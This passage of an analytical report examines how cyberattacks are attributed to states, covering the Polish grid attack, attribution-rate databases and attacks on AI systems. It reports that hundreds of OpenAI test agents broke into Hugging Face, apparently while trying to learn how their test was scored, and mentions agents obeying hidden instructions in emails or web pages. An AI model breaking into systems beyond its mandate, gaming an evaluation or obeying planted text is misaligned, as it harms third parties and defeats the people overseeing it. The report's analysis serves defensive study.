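| CERT Polska | Static Tundra, linked to the FSB | None | Hacked servers and routers that matched the group's known network |
| ESET (2026) | Sandworm | Medium | Malware and methods similar to earlier Sandworm attacks |
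| Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* | Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm | Moderate | Its own work in responding to the attack |

The Hacker News identifies the FSB unit as Center 16. Sandworm is the security industry's name for GRU unit 74455, which CISA and its partners also connect with CARR. So the investigators disagree about whether Russia's security service, the FSB, or its military intelligence agency, the GRU, was responsible.

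They had looked at different parts of the attack. ESET's security software blocked the destructive program, DynoWiper, at a Polish energy company, so ESET could examine the malware directly. CERT Polska traced the intruders' network of hacked devices and found that its communications largely matched Cisco's and the FBI's descriptions of Static Tundra's network. It also compared DynoWiper with Sandworm's older programs and found the similarity too weak to attribute DynoWiper to Sandworm. A script that launched DynoWiper used a known Sandworm technique but shared no code with the group's tools.

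CERT Polska's explanation has a weakness too, because nobody had publicly linked Static Tundra with destructive attacks before. One group may have broken in and the other supplied DynoWiper, but they would have had to share a network, because CERT Polska connects the same one with the initial access, the data theft and the malware delivery. The team says it can't determine whether Sandworm took part.

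The published evidence makes Russia the likely culprit but doesn't establish which agency was behind the attack. That may be enough for a diplomatic protest, but not for sanctions on particular officers. All three investigators point to Russia, but they could be wrong, because each relied at least partly on similarities to earlier Russian operations, which another attacker could try to imitate.

At the smaller heat plant, the intruders tried to remove the evidence. They had entered through a controller, which they damaged so badly that CERT Polska could recover nothing useful from it. They also reset the wind farm's mobile router, but its outdated software kept the record of logins. CERT Polska used that record and the mobile operator's logs to reconstruct the intruders' route in detail, but it did not name a group in its account of the plant.

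### TV5Monde and Hugging Face

In April 2015, hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted messages supporting Islamic State on its social media accounts. They called themselves the CyberCaliphate, and early reports blamed a jihadist group. French investigators later focused on APT28, a hacking group linked to the GRU, and in April 2025 the French government publicly blamed the GRU for the attack.

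The slogans were poor evidence because they were easy to fake. Jihadists would post them, but anyone pretending to be jihadists would too, so they should hardly change the odds that jihadists were responsible. An intruder can also imitate malware or rent a server in another country, but this takes more work and leaves more chances for mistakes.

OpenAI's own agents, not a foreign government, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes it to agents that the company had been testing for hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigated the incident, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

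Hundreds of coordinated intruders could easily have looked like a state operation from the outside. Lin's levels fit the case imperfectly. Investigators could identify the machines, but no person at a keyboard chose to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was responsible for running and containing the agents, but that is different from ordering the attack, and calling the company an adversary in Lin's sense would be misleading.

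### When the target is a model

Investigations usually begin when a computer malfunctions. Lin points out that a program can produce a bad result that is exactly what its inputs should produce, which makes it hard to say that the program malfunctioned. In an evasion attack, if a bank's fraud detector lets through a stolen €350 because the payment looks ordinary, the model has worked as trained. The bank may never open an investigation, and without one it cannot attribute the attack to anyone.

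If the bank does investigate, it may have none of the evidence that investigators used in the Axios case. A poisoned training record can be a genuine transfer with a false label, which leaves no malware to compare and no attacker's server to trace. A modest payment to a new recipient could come from a thief, a foreign intelligence officer or a customer making an ordinary purchase. If the payment is equally likely under each explanation, it doesn't help the bank choose between them.

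Poisoned records might share a statistical pattern, much as WAVESHAPER's versions shared code. But two attackers using the same published method could produce similar patterns, and a careful attacker would make the records look like legitimate ones.

Bank records contain other clues. A thief has to send the money somewhere, and the receiving accounts, phones and cash withdrawals may lead to him. He would be harder to find if he had opened those accounts with false faces, as the man in Amsterdam did. A state that only wanted to weaken the detector could avoid leaving this trail by not taking any money. Using a backdoor may also expose the attacker, because the bank can then search old training data for the same trigger and see whose accounts supplied it.

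Published text, such as the Pravda network's articles, is often easier to trace than payments because someone must register and host the websites. False sensor readings usually require a break-in, which can leave the same kinds of evidence as other break-ins.

An AI agent's log can show that it made a payment without showing who instructed it to. Lin describes a similar case in which an employee named Susan's computer deleted a colleague's file, but she may have been tricked into doing it or someone else may have used her account. If an agent obeyed text hidden in an email or web page, investigators need the original to look for the person who gave the instruction. In the first Bankr theft, the post containing the instruction is gone, and the blockchain record identifies a wallet but not its owner.

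### Whether skill still points to a state

In September 2026, Anthropic argued that skill no longer shows who is behind an attack. It based this on campaigns that a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator each ran with Claude. Even a few such cases make skill weak evidence of a state's involvement.

CrowdStrike still used skill as a clue in the Axios case, judging Famous Chollima less likely partly because the malware was more advanced than the group's usual work. If AI can help an average programmer write better malware, this is the weakest part of CrowdStrike's argument. The reused function names are much better evidence, because a group wouldn't arrive at the same names just by becoming more skilled.

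AI could weaken evidence from code too. According to Anthropic, the espionage operator GTG-20006 had agents rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it, and each rebuild could remove features that link one attack to another. AWS warns that AI also removes the broken language and copied functions that once exposed malicious packages. This has already affected CERT Polska's investigation of a destructive script used against a Polish manufacturer. The script was probably written largely by a language model, and CERT Polska found nothing distinctive in it that would help identify the attacker.

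Other clues survived in Anthropic's cases. Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Russian state espionage because of the operator's methods, the fact that one of the people behind the operation spoke Russian, and its targets, which included Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones. In another case, a French-speaking criminal used AI heavily but still exposed the address of one of his servers and several access tokens for his messaging bots.

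Anthropic could also see how the operators used Claude, which most investigators can't. Attackers could avoid being observed this way by running an openly available model on their own computers.

Language and targets can mislead investigators, as the Islamic State messages at TV5Monde did, but some choices take a lot of work to fake. GTG-20006 spent several days taking apart the software of a drone's vision system and recovering its parts list and suppliers. Military intelligence has a much more obvious use for this information than a criminal does, though a criminal could have done the same work to sell the information or to look like a spy.

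## How often attacks are attributed to states

Successful attribution can mean naming an attacker, naming a state, having a government endorse the claim, or following it with a prosecution or sanctions. A security company may only need to match an attack to a group it already tracks, but a government that wants to protest needs the name of a country. A success rate means little unless its source states which of these outcomes was counted and which attacks were included.

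The share of attacks attributed to states can vary widely depending on what counts as an attribution. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, examined 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018. Somebody publicly named an attacker in 70 of them, or 85 per cent. The researchers counted 58 attributions to a state sponsor. Some incidents may have had more than one of these, so somebody named a state in at most 71 per cent of incidents. Governments took part in only 20 of the 58 attributions, so a government named a state in at most 24 per cent of incidents. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers treated some press reports that quoted anonymous officials as partly governmental.

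Only private actors, including news organisations, named the attacker in 48 of the 70 incidents. Governments named states in a larger share of their attributions (13 of 18) than private actors did (38 of 69). The researchers found that this difference was not statistically significant, but 18 attributions are too few to detect a difference of this size.

Prosecutions and sanctions seem to be much rarer than attributions, but they are hard to express as a rate because one indictment or sanctions package can cover many attacks.

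### What the databases report

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University, added 207 operations to its database in the last quarter of 2025. *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (Zettl-Schabath, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) reports that nobody had attributed 47 per cent of them. The database linked 28 per cent to non-state groups or individuals, 15 per cent to state-affiliated groups and 8 per cent to states themselves.

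If all those attributions are correct, states had some role in at least 23 per cent of the operations, and in as many as 70 per cent if they were also behind every unattributed one. The unattributed share has since stayed at around half. Zettl-Schabath, Hemmelskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, report that 92 of 187 operations were unattributed in the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, report that about 44 per cent of 162 operations were unattributed.

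*Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) counted 41 ransomware attacks in EU countries in 2025. Of these, 23 (56 per cent) had been publicly attributed to a criminal group, in most cases with no country named. Ransomware gangs usually identify themselves because they want the victim to pay, so this figure is weak evidence of how well investigators can identify an attacker who stays silent.

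| Source | What it measures | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Governance Project | Someone named an attacker | 82 suspected state operations, 2016 to early 2018 | 85% |
| The same | A government named a state | The same 82 | At most 24% |
| Carnegie's 2019 count | Believed to be state-sponsored | 94 attacks on financial institutions since 2007 | 24% |
| EuRepoC, late 2025 | Someone named an attacker | 207 operations | 53% |
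| The same | Linked to a state or state-affiliated group | The same 207 | 23% |
| EuRepoC, spring 2026 | Someone named an attacker | 162 operations | 56% |
| EuRepoC, all of 2025 | Someone named a criminal group | 41 ransomware attacks in the EU | 56% |

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, and the defence company BAE Systems counted 94 attacks on finance. They believed that states had sponsored 23 of them, including some that criminals or hacktivists carried out on a state's behalf, Moon reported for Reuters. The number they attributed to states each year rose from two in 2017 to six in 2018. That could mean more attacks by states, better investigations or both.

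The Carnegie Endowment later extended its list to about 200 incidents, marking each one as attributed with high confidence, attributed speculatively or unattributed. From 10 October 2021 to mid-April 2022, it lists 32 incidents, not counting official warnings, a new regulation and a report of a security flaw. It marks 25 of them as unattributed and names a state sponsor for four, one of them speculatively.

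The share attributed to states is higher when measured by money stolen than by number of thefts. The list gives the amount stolen for 14 of the 32 incidents, a total of about $1.9 billion. It attributes only one of these thefts to a state, the North Korean theft of $615 million from the cryptocurrency project Ronin. That is 7 per cent of the thefts but 32 per cent of the money. Investigators also have more reason to keep looking for the culprit when a theft is large.

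### How the choice of cases changes the rate

The 82 incidents behind the 85 per cent figure came from a tracker kept by another US think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations. It includes only suspected state-sponsored operations. Such suspicions usually rest on some evidence about the attacker, so the tracker leaves out many of the attacks that are hardest to attribute.

Suppose states carry out 25 of 100 attacks. Investigators correctly name the state in 15 of the 25. In two more, they suspect a state but can't say which state. The other eight look like ordinary crime or leave no useful evidence.

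| What is counted | Attacks counted | State named | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that someone suspects a state of | 17 | 15 | 88% |
| All attacks | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Attacks that states really carried out | 25 | 15 | 60% |

The true success rate is 60 per cent, but nobody can calculate it without knowing who was behind all 100 attacks. The tracker's rate for suspected attacks can also fall when investigators learn more. If they begin to suspect a state in four of the eight missed attacks but still cannot name it, the tracker's rate drops from 88 to 71 per cent (15 out of 21).

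EuRepoC's espionage figures suggest that this effect is large. In late 2025, EuRepoC attributed 16 espionage operations to China and four to Russia, and had no attribution for 39 more. The unattributed share was 66 per cent, or less if EuRepoC also attributed some operations to other countries, compared with 15 per cent in the tracker of suspected state operations. Spies are more likely than ransomware gangs to work for a state, so many of the 39 could well be state operations that the other tracker would not have included.

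EuRepoC is selective too. It concentrates on politically relevant operations, and since March 2023 it has also systematically recorded attacks on critical infrastructure (Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath 2025, *Cyber Conflict Briefing*). Rates from before and after that change are therefore not strictly comparable. Bendiek and colleagues add that reports on Chinese campaigns often describe one flaw that attackers used against many organisations. EuRepoC can then record only one operation, which makes China's share look smaller.

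Percentages by country often cover only the cases that were linked to a country. In the *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026), China accounts for 37 per cent and Russia for 32 per cent of the activity that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, could link to any country. If that were half of all the activity it recorded, the activity linked to China would be 18.5 per cent of the total, and an unknown part of the other half could also come from China.

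### How long attribution takes

EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* shows that most attributions come within four months of the start of an attack, while some take 50 months or longer. It also says that the vast majority of recorded incidents are eventually attributed. Late attributions could explain why about half of the incidents in quarterly reports are unattributed. If 80 per cent of incidents were eventually attributed, and two-thirds of those attributions came within four months, a count at four months would show 53 per cent attributed.

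EuRepoC finds that attribution is getting faster on average, but acknowledges that old, unsolved cases could still change the average. If investigators attributed half of each year's attacks after two months and the other half after 50, the average delay for old attacks would be 26 months. For attacks that began within the past year, the average would be two months, because the slow attributions would not have happened yet. Attribution would appear to have become 13 times faster, even though investigators were working at the same speed.

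The delay between an attack and its attribution also depends on whose attribution is counted. Soon after the August 2024 attack on Germany's air traffic control, media reports suggested that Russia was responsible. The German government officially blamed the GRU-linked group APT28 on 12 December 2025, about 16 months after the attack.

Governments rarely make such accusations together. According to Bendiek and colleagues, EuRepoC recorded no joint attribution in 2025 for a specific attack on an EU target. It recorded five for attacks elsewhere, and EU countries took part in two of those. Nine EU countries helped write the December 2025 advisory on pro-Russian hacktivists, but Denmark did not take part and blamed Russia separately nine days later.

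On 13 July 2026, the EU accused the FSB's 16th Centre of controlling several hacking groups, including Turla, in *Cyber / Russia*, a statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. CyberScoop's *Europe strikes out against Russia’s Turla over espionage, ‘destructive attacks’* (2026) reports that the EU, its member states and the United Kingdom also blamed the FSB for the winter attacks on Poland's energy grid, which had taken place six and a half months earlier.

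The joint statement supports the Polish investigators over ESET and Dragos, which had pointed to the GRU instead. But it isn't necessarily new evidence, because the governments may have relied largely on the Polish investigation.

The EU worded its statement with state responsibility in mind. CyberScoop quotes it as saying that some of the criminals, hacktivists and companies linked to Russia act under Russia's "instructions, direction or control". This phrase closely follows the legal test for holding a state responsible for a private group's actions, though the quoted sentence doesn't specify which groups meet that test.

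The EU then sanctioned nine individuals and four entities (Eunews, 2026). The EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* calls this the EU's biggest package of cyber sanctions. Some of the targeting had begun years earlier. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) says the FSB had been targeting email accounts at the armed forces ministry since 2017.

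### Attacks on AI systems

None of these rates is specific to attacks on AI. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident database all contain relevant cases, but counting every entry would be misleading. ATLAS includes attacks by researchers as well as criminals. The other two collect many kinds of harm involving AI, including deepfakes that deceived people rather than AI systems. One incident can also appear in several databases, as the theft from the trading agent AIXBT does.

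The table below applies a narrower rule to the incidents in the preceding sections, plus one more that EuRepoC recorded. An attack counts if it worked against an AI product in real use, either by deceiving a model or by tampering with software built for AI. Demonstrations, failed attempts and cases with a disputed cause don't count. Each campaign counts once, and the list ends on 30 September 2026.

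| Attack | Sector | Actor | Who has been identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake licences accepted by ID.me | Unemployment benefits | Criminal | One man, prosecuted |
| Animated photos in Shanghai | Tax | Criminals | Two people, charged |
| Stolen face scans in Thailand | Banking | Criminals | The group GoldFactory |
| Altered ID photos in Indonesia | Lending | Probably criminals | Nobody |
| Blended faces in Amsterdam | Banking | Criminal | One man, convicted |
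| Videos of blinking faces in Ahmedabad | National identity system, lending | Alleged criminals | Seven people, arrested |
| First theft from a Bankr wallet | Cryptocurrency | Unknown | Nobody |
| Meta's support chatbot | Social media | Unknown | Nobody |
| Operators of GTG-1002 deceiving Claude | AI services | State-linked | A group linked to China |
| LiteLLM | AI software | Criminals | The group TeamPCP |
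| Mini Shai-Hulud | AI and other software | Criminals | The group TeamPCP |
| xinference | AI software | Unknown | No confirmed attacker |
| MemOS | AI software | Unknown | Nobody |
| Malicious OpenClaw add-ons | AI agents | Unknown | Nobody |

The additional case dates from late May 2026. Zettl-Schabath and colleagues report that someone manipulated Meta's AI support chatbot to get into the Instagram accounts of well-known people, including an inactive account of Barack Obama's. Anti-American posts then appeared on the accounts. EuRepoC lists the attacker as unknown. The posts could suggest a hostile state, but anyone could have written them.

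Investigators or prosecutors have identified someone in eight of the 14 cases: individuals in four, a criminal group in three and a state-linked group, GTG-1002, in one. Zettl-Schabath and colleagues call GTG-1002 Chinese, while CERT-EU says only that it was "reportedly China-linked". Nobody has named a state in the finance cases, and the list contains no attack on a model in a power grid or factory.

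These percentages describe only the cases on the list, not attacks on AI in general. Cases that led to a trial or a detailed investigation are much more likely to have a usable public account, so the list probably makes identifying attackers look easier than it is.

Small changes to the rule for including cases would also change the results a great deal. Including Axios, the general web package, would add a case linked to North Korea. Counting every misuse of Claude would add a Russia-linked espionage operator and several criminals. Including attempts would add the Social Design Agency's plan to influence chatbots and probably the Pravda network. Including demonstrations would inflate the share of attacks with an identified attacker, because researchers publish under their own names. Adding just the attacks on Proofpoint, Cylance and Microsoft's Copilot would raise that share from 57 to 65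 per cent.

None of the finance cases has been attributed to a state, but that may change too. Carnegie Endowment's *A Review of Past Cyber Incidents Involving Financial Institutions*, which covers the years up to 2016, found no public evidence that states had manipulated the integrity of financial data, and took this as a sign of restraint. Yet its list included the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, in which malware deleted transfer records and manipulated reported balances. The review described the thieves as cybercriminals, but by 2019 Carnegie was attributing the theft to North Korea.

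### Attacks that nobody reports

These databases include only attacks that someone has noticed and made public. If banks noticed one in five evasion attacks and disclosed half of those, the public record would contain one in ten. Attackers who find a weakness in a fraud detector have good reason to keep quiet so they can use it again.

Databases can also miss cases that do become public. In *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a paper for NATO's cyber defence centre, Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues (2021) warn that the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker is in English and may leave out some attributions. They found that US companies and the US government made the most attributions. This might reflect where investigators and their readers are as much as where attacks happen.

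Reporting laws should make the record more complete. The Carnegie Endowment notes that in November 2021 three US regulators adopted a rule for banks and their service providers that gives banks 36 hours to report a serious computer security incident. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to report major technology incidents. A 2022 US law directs CISA to write rules requiring critical infrastructure operators to report substantial incidents within 72 hours.

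These laws probably won't reveal many attacks on models. They mostly cover damage to computer systems and services, and a fraud detector that gives one stolen payment a low risk score is still running normally. A poisoned training database is more likely to be covered, but the bank would have to discover it. Regulators also generally keep the reports confidential, so researchers may see only summaries.

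The EU's AI Act will require the makers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Credit-scoring models count as high-risk, but the act exempts models that detect financial fraud and software that only verifies identity, such as the face checks that criminals have repeatedly defeated. The reporting requirement may therefore not cover two of the most exposed kinds of model in finance.

Attackers can remain unidentified even when reporting is complete. EU institutions are legally required to report significant incidents to CERT-EU, which handled nine in 2025. It traced them to five distinct attackers but could not identify at least two. Microsoft linked a wave of attacks on SharePoint servers to three Chinese groups, but CERT-EU declined to do the same and tracked the attackers it had seen under its own label. This caution lowers the share of incidents CERT-EU attributes, but it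 may make its published attributions more reliable.

### Whether the attributions are right

A high attribution rate is useful only if the attributions are correct, and wrong attributions can raise the rate. If investigators in the example with 100 attacks also wrongly blamed states for three attacks by criminals, the attribution rate in the tracker of suspected state attacks would rise from 88 per cent to 90 per cent, or 18 out of 20.

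Checking an attribution takes independent evidence, such as a confession, a conviction or a leaked record. Governments seldom provide it. Derian-Toth and colleagues observe that accused states typically dismiss the claims as "baseless accusations" whoever makes them, so a denial is almost useless as evidence. Courts can seldom try suspects whose own government protects them.

Some early suspicions of state involvement appear to have been wrong. In 2014, hackers stole contact details for more than 80 million account holders at the US bank JPMorgan, and some people speculated that the Russian government was involved. US authorities instead indicted four men in November 2015, alleging that the breach was part of a criminal operation that had earned them $100 million.

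A database can also undercount state attacks by recording them as ordinary crime. A group claiming ties to Islamic State broke into the Warsaw Stock Exchange's networks in October 2014 and published brokers' login details. NATO officials later said privately that they believed the real attacker was APT28, a Russian state group. Zettl-Schabath and colleagues describe a more recent case in which investigators linked the Chaos ransomware operation to MuddyWater, an Iranian state group.

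A withdrawn attribution may still turn out to be right. Derian-Toth and colleagues cite the 2019–2020 attack on Austria's foreign ministry as an example of the media spreading incomplete information, because commentators blamed Russia and the claim was later withdrawn. In July 2026, the EU formally attributed the attack to the Russia-linked group Turla. Austria then summoned Russia's ambassador, CERT-EU reports. The commentators may have been right, though perhaps without enough evidence at the time.

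Attackers occasionally provide proof of a state's involvement by accident. A North Korean hacker infected his own computer with malware that steals passwords and other data, which let investigators confirm North Korea's part in an attack through Polyfill.io, a service that supplied code to websites. The evidence is unusually good because it came from the hacker's own machine rather than from a resemblance to earlier attacks.

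A few cases like these can't provide an error rate. Even if investigators could check ten attributions chosen at random and found all ten correct, up to about a quarter of all attributions might still be wrong. With an error rate of 26 per cent, the chance of ten correct results in a row is

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

or one in twenty. The cases that investigators can check aren't a random sample, either. They tend to involve careless attackers, or suspects in countries that are willing to arrest them.

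CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026) reports that Australian police have arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP, which may provide the next good check on who is behind attacks on AI software. If the case goes to trial, evidence from their computers and messages could show whether the group carried out both the LiteLLM and Mini Shai-Hulud attacks, and whether anyone else was paying for the stolen keys.
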